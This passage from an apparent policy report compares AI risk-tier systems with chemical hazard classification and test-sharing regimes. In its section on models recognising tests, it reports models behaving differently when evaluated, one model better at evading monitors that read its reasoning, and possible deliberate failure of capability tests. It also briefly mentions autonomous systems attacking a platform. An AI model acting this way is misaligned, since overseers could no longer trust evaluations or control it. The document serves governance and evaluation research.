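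OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, so the test could not measure any greater ability. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts then watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combine them into attacks. OpenAI weighed several kinds of evidence to classify Astra, as experts do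 for a GHS carcinogen, rather than relying on a single measurement such as the LD50 that can classify a poison.

OpenAI released Astra in September even though it was in the top tier, Critical. The company had trained it to refuse more harmful requests and restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers. In a set of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. In GHS terms, these measures reduce the risk but not the hazard, so Astra stayed in the Critical tier, which is based on what the model can do with the right tools and access.

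Astra also exposed a practical problem with scales that have a highest tier. The GHS puts every chemical above a toxicity cut-off in Category 1, however toxic it is, and has never needed a more severe category. But AI models keep improving, so a tier that separates out the most dangerous models this year may include most new models in two years. The EU's code deals with this by always requiring a tier that the model has not reached.

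### One model under every system

The table compares the systems on what they classify, the property they measure, where they put the cut-off and what follows.

| System | What it classifies | Property | Cut-off | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, uses | AI systems | Purpose | Lists in the law | A ban, high-risk duties or disclosure |
| EU, models | General-purpose models | Capability, presumed from computing power | More than 10²⁵ operations | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
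| California and New York | Models and their developers | Computing power and revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations and, for the main duties, $500 million a year | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents |
| South Korea | Uses, and systems built with very large amounts of computing power | Purpose or computing power | A list, or 10²⁶ operations with other conditions | Risk management and, for listed uses, human oversight |
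| China's 2025 framework | Applications of AI | Setting, capability and scale | Descriptions of each grade | Non-binding advice |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy | Models, in one case with their use | Capability and reliance | Written descriptions | Planned safeguards and published risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | Models before safeguards | Mostly expected harm | Written descriptions | Security level and review before release |
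| OpenAI | Models with tools | Capability | Written descriptions | Safeguards before release or during development |

Suppose an American company with yearly revenue of $2 billion uses a total of 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model from the earlier calculation. Given the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, as Astra can. It gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons and speeds up AI research only slightly. One customer uses it in Germany and South Korea to rank job applicants. Another uses it to write product descriptions.

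| System | Result |
|---|---|
| EU, uses | The hiring tool is high-risk, with duties from December 2027. The product descriptions are not |
| EU, models | Presumed to have systemic risk |
| California and New York | Outside both laws |
| South Korea | The hiring tool is probably high-impact. The model is below the cut-off for the separate safety duties |
| China's 2025 framework | Different grades for the two uses, depending partly on the number of users |
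| Anthropic's voluntary policy | Below the thresholds for weapons and research, and no threshold for cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind | At the critical cyber level if the help it gives attackers adds expected harm at severe scale |
| OpenAI | Critical for cyberattacks, below High for the other two risks |

The model is in OpenAI's highest tier, but California's law for the most advanced AI does not cover it. If the company had trained it less efficiently, using 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to reach the same abilities, California's law would cover it, and New York's would too from January. The model would be no more dangerous, and OpenAI would still place it in the same tier.

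If a company with revenue of $400 million had trained that larger model, it would still be a frontier model under California law, but the company would not have to publish a safety framework. If the German customer stopped using the model to rank applicants, the high-risk duties would no longer apply, although the model could still break into computers.

### Different lines and different objects

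Some of these disagreements are about where to draw a line. The EU sets its cut-off at 10²⁵ training operations and California at 10²⁶. Anthropic's test for automated research requires progress to be twice as fast, and OpenAI's highest level requires it to be about five times as fast. The parties would only have to agree on a number, as with the old EU and Indian cut-offs for acute toxicity.

The EU's tier for hiring tools and OpenAI's tier for cyberattacks can't be put on a single numerical scale, because the first grades a use and the second an ability. They don't need to be, since the EU already runs separate systems for uses and for models, and a product can come under both, just as a liquid can be both flammable and toxic. The main risk is confusion over terms, because "high-risk" in the AI Act and "High" at OpenAI look like grades on the same scale.

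The cyber thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are harder to reconcile. Both companies classify models, and Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would result, so a model can reach the first without reaching the second. For example, a model might be able to break into hospital networks unaided, but only by using $1 million of computing power each time. It might meet OpenAI's description, which does not mention cost. Few criminals would pay that much, so the expected harm might stay below Google DeepMind's level until the price fell. The companies would have to choose between ability and harm before they could usefully discuss a common cut-off, so Anterola and colleagues begin their proposal by translating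 both thresholds into expected harm.

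## Whether AI tiers could share classes and cut-offs

In 1992 the main systems for classifying chemicals had different classes and cut-offs, and eleven years later governments had one system. The argument that AI tiers could converge in the same way has five premises:

1. AI models have hazards that experts can classify separately from how people use the models.
2. The rival tier systems already track overlapping hazards.
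3. Other jurisdictions can rely on a test done in one of them.
4. Companies and governments gain from agreeing.
5. They can revise the classes fast enough to keep up with the technology.

Governments can agree on common classes even if some of these conditions are only partly met. They agreed on the GHS health criteria without requiring common tests, and on cancer categories without a measure of potency. But if nobody can separate AI hazards from uses, or if the existing tier systems track different hazards, negotiators could not draw up a common table.

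### Capability as a hazard

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the basic reason for classifying models by what they can do. Many abilities have both good and bad uses, so a model that helps chemists develop medicines may also help terrorists develop toxins. The paper calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but hazard classes can still be based on it, just as chemicals are classed by LD50 even though LD50 is an imperfect proxy for the number of poisonings.

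A harder problem is that a model's capabilities depend on more than its file. Four things affect them, and each has a rough counterpart in chemistry.

| What varies | Effect | Nearest counterpart in chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and computing budget | The model can do tasks it could not do alone | Physical state, such as a gas under pressure |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | The model gains abilities or stops refusing requests | A reaction that produces something more dangerous |
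| Safeguards | The same ability is harder to reach | Packaging |
| Form of release | More or fewer people can reach the ability | Exposure |

A model's tools and budget can greatly affect how well it performs. Anterola and colleagues cite tests on a simulated company network in which models' performance rose by up to 59% when testers allowed 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. Testers therefore can't say whether a model can break into such a network without stating the budget. Toxicologists have the same problem with inhaled chemicals, so they state LC50s for four hours of exposure. The GHS also takes physical state into account, as with compressed nitrogen. An AI class could similarly apply to a model with stated tools and a stated budget. Google DeepMind already tries to test its models with the kind of software and computing power that later products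 will give them.

The GHS rules for mixtures carry over less well. For acute toxicity, a classifier uses test data on the whole mixture if they exist, and otherwise calculates the toxicity from the ingredients. Evaluators can test a model and its tools together, but they have no formula for calculating the combined risk from the parts. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a model succeeds at two of them 90% of the time and at the third 1% of the time. It completes the attack in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.8%, of attempts. A tool that raises the third step to 90% raises the total to 73%. Adding harmless water to a poison only dilutes it, but adding this tool, which may be harmless by itself, makes the attack 90 times more likely to succeed.

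Caputo and colleagues recommend classifying a model repeatedly, from before training until after release, because a developer can't foresee every tool that customers will add, and new software or new ways around its safeguards can make an old model more dangerous. A capability score would therefore be valid for only a limited time, whereas a company can still use an LD50 that it measured in 1985.

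Fine-tuning matters most when a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone with enough skill can then retrain it. The GHS classifies some chemicals by what they produce on contact with water, even if the company sells them dry. By the same logic, the class of an open model should reflect the most dangerous version that a competent user could cheaply make.

Safeguards are easier to deal with because companies already leave them out of the classification, as OpenAI did with Astra. Google DeepMind first assesses a model's "inherent" risk without safeguards, then the risk that remains once they are in place. The form of release mostly affects exposure, but publishing the weights also lets others fine-tune the model.

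Experts can classify cyber and weapons capabilities apart from their use, provided they fix the tools, the budget and the date. They can't do this for thresholds that describe what is happening at a company. Applying those thresholds is more like measuring a solvent's fumes in one factory than classifying the solvent. Anthropic's threshold for AI that people rely on heavily is one example. Google DeepMind's thresholds for automated research are partly another, because the company may judge them by how much its own research has sped up.

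### Where the company thresholds match

Anterola and colleagues compared the wording published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found more overlap at the lower levels than at the upper ones.

| Risk | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI's High roughly matches Google DeepMind's only level. Anthropic has none | OpenAI's Critical has no counterpart |
| Chemical and biological weapons | All three are similar | Anthropic's and OpenAI's are loosely similar. Google DeepMind has none |

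Similarly worded thresholds can still lead to different decisions. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed its lower weapons threshold. It also conceded that many models had already crossed the upper threshold if the wording was read literally, which it had not intended. Anthropic revised the upper threshold in May, so Anterola and colleagues quoted an earlier version.

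Two models from April 2026 show the effect of a missing threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classed it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold to apply. Anthropic still restricted access to the model, as Epoch AI reported in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), so the companies differed more in what their policies required than in whether they acted.

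Legal duties overlap too. OpenAI (2026) published a single Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit both California's law and the EU's code. Both let the company write its own tiers, so the single framework is weaker evidence of agreement between them than it looks.

The rival systems therefore track overlapping hazards, but AI companies can't yet negotiate where to put a cut-off because they have no common scale for measuring those hazards. The chemical negotiators did have one. The EU and India disagreed about what to call a chemical with an LD50 of 257 mg/kg, but both understood the measurement. Anterola and colleagues tried to provide a common scale for AI.

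### Converting cyber thresholds into expected harm

To compare OpenAI's cyber thresholds with Google DeepMind's, Anterola and colleagues convert abilities into expected harm. For each kind of attack they calculate:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, summed over all kinds of attack.

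For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, the paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. It assumes that a model like Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed, so the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Over ten kinds of attack, the added harm totals $67.9 billion if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers.

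They then apply a release multiplier, which compares each form of release with that kind of public access. The multiplier can exceed 1 because people who have the weights can copy the model and remove its safeguards. The last column shows the result if worldwide cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion or $1 trillion a year instead of the central figure of $500 billion.

| Form of release | Multiplier | Added harm per year | Range |
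|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.6 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Below $0.01 billion | Below $0.01 billion |

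Some multipliers vary with the attacker. Vetting keeps out most petty criminals, but a government can pose as a legitimate customer.

The paper compares these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's law. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows (1 ÷ 67.9) to stay below that figure. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because the law refers to damage from a single incident, while most of the paper's total comes from large numbers of small crimes.

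Only the $500 billion figure has an outside source, a survey of earlier estimates with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The split among the ten kinds of attack, the amount AI adds to each, and all the multipliers are the paper's own choices. The paper states this and calls the result an illustration.

The choices change the estimate a great deal. The 60% success rate for ransomware comes from the tests on the simulated network. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps instead gives 8.4%, which would cut the added harm from ransomware from $12 billion to $1.7 billion. The calculation also includes only the harm from extra attacks due to AI. If existing attackers used the model too and succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, the added harm would rise to $32 billion.

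Anterola and colleagues consider it robust that the added harm from public access to such a model exceeds $1 billion under every baseline. They also found that about $18 billion would remain even if AI helped defenders enough to cancel all the added harm from phishing and other low-skill crime. But that figure is based on the 60% success rate and the central baseline. Combining the same defensive benefit with the paper's own 8.4% rate and $100 billion baseline is extreme, but it leaves only about $0.55 billion.

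### A cut-off for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose a cut-off for cyberattacks that does not depend on these dollar figures. A model would cross it by completing all 32 steps of the attack on the simulated network using at most 100 million tokens. No model had done so before 2026, and they think a boundary between "never" and "sometimes" is easier to defend than one at a success rate of, say, 5%.

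The paper requires the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result. It doesn't, because a single success always puts the lower end above zero. A model that truly succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the line in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The paper is right that everyone would have to fix the number of attempts in advance, because that number is effectively part of the cut-off.

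The proposal also outlines higher levels, for models that find unknown flaws by themselves and for models that break into well-defended targets. Those levels are now more useful than the lowest one, which two models had crossed three months before the proposal appeared.

The authors use "harmonisation" to mean a minimum standard that companies may exceed by setting stricter thresholds, whereas GHS cut-offs can be neither tightened nor loosened. A customer who learns that a model has crossed its developer's threshold would therefore know only that the threshold is at least as strict as the minimum. A shared minimum is adequate for preventing a race to the bottom but less useful for comparing two models.

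### Why biology has no cut-off yet

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with casualties instead of dollars, but they don't put numbers into it. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they harm. Experts can estimate these quantities but can't check their estimates against actual attacks.

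The formula still helps to show which evidence is missing. An attack requires several stages, and its overall chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each stage. AI models have so far helped most with information. Raising the chance at one stage from 50% to 100% can at most double the overall chance, which stays very low if the physical stages remain difficult. The paper warns that laboratory automation and AI design tools are eroding those physical barriers, so the overall chance may not stay low.

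They found no test that covers the whole chain, that outsiders have validated and on which models have not already reached the top score. The closest were Anthropic's trials of how much a model improves the protocols that people write. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Alternatively, Opus 4.6 may have recognised the test.

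Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to set a numerical minimum. AI companies have in effect started to grade the strength of the evidence instead, as the GHS does for carcinogens. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it met the threshold, and Anthropic did much the same with Opus 4. A common scheme could explicitly separate models that have demonstrated a capability from those whose developers can't rule it out.

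### A rate of progress for automated AI research

Anterola and colleagues think a common threshold for automated AI research is achievable now. They propose that a model crosses the threshold if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

Two company thresholds can both be read as 12 months of extra progress. Anthropic's requires progress at twice the normal rate, measured over a year, which adds (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months. OpenAI's requires five times the 2024 rate for "several months", which adds (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months if "several" means three. Google DeepMind's threshold also fits, but only because the company does not say how much faster "substantially" is.

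The paper measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, the score of its best model rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Mythos Preview. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 and below the proposed threshold.

It is also above the doubling in Anthropic's policy, which counts only if Anthropic finds it plausible that automation was largely responsible. The proposed minimum is looser than that policy because it requires a faster pace. A company that progressed at four times the trend for two years would gain 72 months of extra progress and never cross the line. A limit of 12 months of extra progress, however quickly it accumulates, would close this gap and follow from the paper's own comparison. By that measure, Mythos Preview represented about seven months.

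Meeting the threshold also doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, because the company might have bought more chips. The stated reason for using it anyway is that faster progress makes other risks worse, whatever the cause. That is a reasonable case for monitoring a company. But it moves the threshold further from classifying a model, so although this threshold looks the easiest to harmonise, it is also the least like a GHS hazard class.

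### Tiers based on harm or on capability

Caputo and colleagues made the general case for tiers based on expected harm in their 2025 Oxford memo, which drew on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. A capability tier shows that a model can do something dangerous, but not how much harm to expect. If companies estimated the probability and severity of harm, governments could add up the risk from all of them. A company could also estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk and choose the cheapest combination that makes the risk acceptable.

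In one of the memo's examples, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5%, respectively, might both be unacceptable. Other industries already work with such limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the American rule that failures preventing an aircraft from flying and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. They add that a common unit would keep a company from unknowingly tolerating far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

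The main objection is that the risk estimates are too uncertain. Aviation regulators have decades of accident records, but there are few incidents to use in estimating the risks of advanced AI. Companies know their models and governments know more about potential attackers, so neither has all the information. Koessler and colleagues also point out that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates. They recommend that governments and companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but not let the estimates alone determine them.

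Caputo and colleagues accept part of this objection. They would use numerical estimates where possible, tiers based on harmful scenarios where estimates aren't workable, and tiers based on capabilities where scenarios aren't workable either. They think cyberattacks are the best candidate for numerical estimates, because victims report many incidents and small harms will probably appear before large ones. They also recommend safety buffers that grow with the uncertainty. If the limit were $1 billion a year and an estimate could be five times too low, a company would have to treat any estimate above $200 million as over the limit. On Anterola and colleagues' figures, even release to vetted customers, at $320 million, would no longer be within the limit.

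A further objection to harmonisation is that expected harm differs between countries. Koessler and colleagues offer a partial answer: regulators may need to count harm wherever it occurs, because developers sell their services worldwide and a cyberattack can hit any country. If every government counted worldwide harm, they would in principle be estimating the same number. They would still have different intelligence about attackers, and would have to agree on how much harm to tolerate, as the ICH did for impurities.

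Under a useful test proposed in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Thresholds based on expected harm do not yet pass this test. Even within a single team, Anterola and colleagues got two success rates for the same attack that differed by a factor of seven. Capability thresholds come closer to passing, at least for cyberattacks. The most promising common scheme would therefore define classes and cut-offs by capability, use harm estimates to help choose the cut-offs, and leave the acceptable level of risk to each government. The GHS follows the same division, using hazard where this scheme would use capability.

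### An illustrative set of building blocks

The table below is illustrative, and no government or company has proposed it. It arranges existing thresholds as GHS-style classes, with Category 1 the highest. Evaluators would test each model with good tools, a fixed budget and no safeguards.

| Hazard class | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help | Completes all 32 steps of the attack on the simulated network | Completes 16 or more steps on average |
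| Chemical and biological weapons | Replaces the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon | Gives people with basic training significant help with a known weapon | Gives more limited but material help |
| Automated AI research | Replaces a leading research team at a similar cost | Assists every researcher as a capable engineer would | None |
| Harmful manipulation | Can substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | None | None |

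The manipulation class follows the level that Google DeepMind announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Only the two lower cyber categories have measured cut-offs comparable to an LD50. Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged 11 steps, would fall outside the cyber class. Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, would be in Category 3, and GPT-5.5 would be at least in Category 2. The other classes would depend on expert judgement, as many GHS health classes do.

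A jurisdiction could leave out any class. A country with no AI developers might omit automated research, and a financial regulator might adopt only cyberattacks. Within a class, a jurisdiction could also drop Category 3, or both Categories 2 and 3. It could not adopt Category 2 without Category 1, lower the Category 3 cut-off to 12 steps, or merge Categories 1 and 2 under a new name. These restrictions cut the number of possible selections from 512 (2⁹) to 96 (4 × 4 × 3 × 2). Any two jurisdictions would still apply the same criteria in every category they both adopted.

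The next table shows roughly which blocks the three companies' present policies contain.

| Hazard class | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | None | 2, with no separate 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3, with no separate 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Automated AI research | 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None | 1 | None |

Google DeepMind's framework would break the no-gap rule in two classes. Its critical levels have no upper limit, so they would include a model in Category 1 but not distinguish it from one in Category 2. The company could fix this by adding a level at the top. The framework also has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness but no critical level, which would be another gap if negotiators made stealth a separate class.

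Anthropic's voluntary policy would comply even though it omits cyberattacks. Leaving out a whole class of severe AI hazards would matter more than leaving out the mild end of a chemical class, so governments might want to make some classes compulsory, as the EU's code already does with its four risks.

GHS numbering would also make it hard to add a higher category for more capable models, because negotiators would have to renumber every category below it. Numbering categories upwards, as Anthropic does with its safety levels, would avoid this. The no-gap rule would then require every jurisdiction that had adopted a class to add each new top category as soon as the negotiators agreed on it.

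## Whether model evaluations could become common test methods

Shared classes for AI hazards would save little work if every government had to test every model again. The argument for convergence therefore depends on one jurisdiction being able to rely on tests done in another. Chemical regulators have relied on each other's tests since 1981, two decades before they agreed on the GHS.

### What makes a chemical test portable

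The OECD's system combines written test methods, rules for running a laboratory, and a duty to accept the results.

A test guideline describes a method in enough detail for any competent laboratory to repeat it. Under guideline 423, one of the guidelines for acute oral toxicity, the laboratory gives three rats the chemical at a dose of 5, 50, 300 or 2,000 mg/kg. It then repeats the dose, moves to another one or stops, depending on how many rats die. The four doses are the upper limits of GHS Categories 1 to 4, so the laboratory can find the category without measuring an exact LD50.

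Good laboratory practice (GLP) is a set of rules for how laboratories conduct and record studies. A laboratory must put one person in charge of each study, write the plan before starting, archive the raw data, and have staff from outside the study check the work. Government inspectors visit laboratories and compare finished reports with the raw data. In the 1970s American investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest testing firms, had fabricated results from animal studies, which a more detailed test method would not have prevented.

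APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* describes a system in which authorities must accept data from a laboratory in any other participating country if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). The system covers the OECD's 38 members and seven other countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. An authority can still draw its own conclusions from the data. The laboratory may belong to the company that makes the chemical, so the system depends more on independent inspectors than on independent testers.

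*Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (OECD, 2019) estimates that all the OECD's work on chemical safety saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. An earlier estimate, based on data from 2006 to 2008, was €177 million. Elsewhere the OECD credits the whole €309 million to mutual acceptance of data, but this is only part of its chemical safety work, so the savings from mutual acceptance must be smaller.

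Because this system already existed, the GHS negotiators could accept any validated method for health hazards and leave the details to the OECD. They had less freedom with physical hazards, where the result can depend on the apparatus. A liquid usually has a higher measured flash point in an open cup than in a closed one, because vapour escapes from the open cup. The GHS criteria for flammable liquids therefore call for closed-cup tests.

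AI capability scores, like flash points, depend heavily on the test set-up. The definition of a common AI class would probably have to specify the test, as the proposed cyber cut-off does with a simulated 32-step attack.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Ten governments and blocs founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its early joint exercises, members mainly studied the test methods themselves.

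| Exercise | Design | What the institutes learned about method |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on inventing facts that were not in a supplied text, and in several languages | Seemingly small differences in method could change the results |
| First half of 2025 | Singapore led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, with over 6,000 translated prompts on five kinds of harm | Safeguards varied by language and by harm, and AI graders were not equally reliable in every language |
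| July 2025 | Tests of AI agents, which act through software tools. Singapore led on data leaks and fraud, and the United Kingdom on cyberattacks | The institutes concentrated on problems of method, because agent testing was too new for the scores to mean much |

The language results matter for any rule on accepting foreign tests, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Telugu. India therefore couldn't rely on a British test in English alone. Literal translation doesn't solve the problem, since a fraud prompt that mentions American cheques may make little sense in Kenya. The institutes recommended adapting prompts to the local culture, but then the laboratories are no longer asking exactly the same questions.

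Before the OECD adopts a new guideline for testing chemicals, several laboratories usually test the same substances to see whether they get the same results. The institutes' exercises are an early version of this, but they have not yet led to a rule requiring any member to accept another's results.

### Standards and official guidance

The main international standards for managing AI risk are ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, both from 2023. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these mostly address AI systems built for one kind of task and were largely developed before general-purpose models became prominent. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, so an auditor can certify a company under it without testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

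In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. They missed their original deadline of April 2025 and did not put a draft out for public consultation until that October, when they released one on quality management. The European Commission cited the delay when it proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The standards cover areas such as risk management, record-keeping and accuracy, so even when complete they won't provide a common test for whether a general-purpose model can help someone build a weapon.

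Official guidance on testing is closer to what a common method would need. In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, which covers how to choose a test, run it and report the results. The UK AI Security Institute offers free software called Inspect, which runs evaluations and logs the settings and the model's responses. If two laboratories share their Inspect logs, they can see whether they gave the model the same tools and the same number of attempts. Neither the guide nor the software is compulsory.

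### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, unlike a chemical, which has the same effect on a rat whether or not anyone is testing it. This is a particular problem for tests of behaviour, such as tests of whether a model deceives its users or works against its developer.

Apollo Research, which runs such tests, examined Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 but gave no formal assessment. According to Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes with a model), Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. OpenAI reported in its November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

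Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models working against people was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

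Capability tests are less vulnerable to a model recognising that it is being tested. The model can fail on purpose, but it cannot fake an ability it lacks, such as breaking into a network. A success is therefore good evidence of the ability in any country, provided that the model had not seen the answer in training or exploited a fault in the test. A failure is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because the model may have held back or the testers may not have tried hard enough.

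### Results that depend on the tester

A common class for cyberattacks would require testers to give a model the same tools and token budget. Testers would still differ in how well they write the instructions and adapt the tools to the model, and that skill is harder to standardise.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR pays people to do the tasks and uses their times as the scale, so the result also varies with who those people are.

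In ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the author recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about the human times. The rate at which horizons double moved by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less stable:

- Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.
- A systematic error as large as the difference between individual people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

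With an error of that size, a model with a measured horizon of 12 hours could have a true horizon of anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Governments could still use such a test to follow progress, but not to decide whether a model had exceeded a limit of, say, 16 hours.

The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Above that range, difficulty rose steadily with human time. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If regulators put two cut-offs between 2 and 30 minutes, they would separate models with almost the same ability.

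An imprecise test can still be useful. LD50s for the same chemical can differ severalfold between laboratories, and the GHS accommodates this with broad categories. Category 3 for oral toxicity, for example, covers a sixfold range. AI categories could be broad too, but models would soon move through them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November 2026 update, puts the doubling time for models' time horizons at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the best models would cross even a tenfold category in about a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

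### Tests that models outgrow

METR's own tests show how quickly this happens. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that the best models could do almost all of the tasks used by METR, where she works. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at the November rate.

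METR then added harder tasks, on which Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Calibrating 50 tasks of 27 hours, with three people attempting each, would take 4,050 hours, about two years' work for one person. If progress continued at the same rate, METR would need tasks ten times as long a year later. Cotra notes that METR already had to guess the human times for many of its longest tasks.

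METR has also added tasks that cannot be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This result is informative about the models, but another laboratory's staff might have judged the same designs differently. A common method for such tasks would also have to standardise the judges, by training them on the same examples and measuring how often they agree.

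### Tests that have to stay secret

The OECD can publish every detail of a toxicity test without changing the result. AI evaluators often can't publish their questions without affecting the result, because a developer may then train a model on them, on purpose or by accident. Publishing a test of a model's biology knowledge may also give an attacker useful information.

Keeping test questions secret makes results harder to check. A government that receives a score of 80% but not the questions cannot judge whether they were difficult, whether the model had been trained on them or whether the answers were correct. One solution would be to publish the method and a few sample questions, keep the rest in a pool that several governments' institutes share, and replace questions regularly. The institutes would first have to show that different sets of questions were equally difficult, as examination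 boards do, and they would also have to trust one another with dangerous questions.

### Laboratory inspectors and embedded assessors

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared such assessors to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Laboratory inspection is another useful comparison, because chemical regulators rely on it to accept tests from other countries.

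According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators previously often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught the problem behind a mid-2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

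Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares inspection with two of these arrangements. The OpenAI terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

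| | GLP inspection | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
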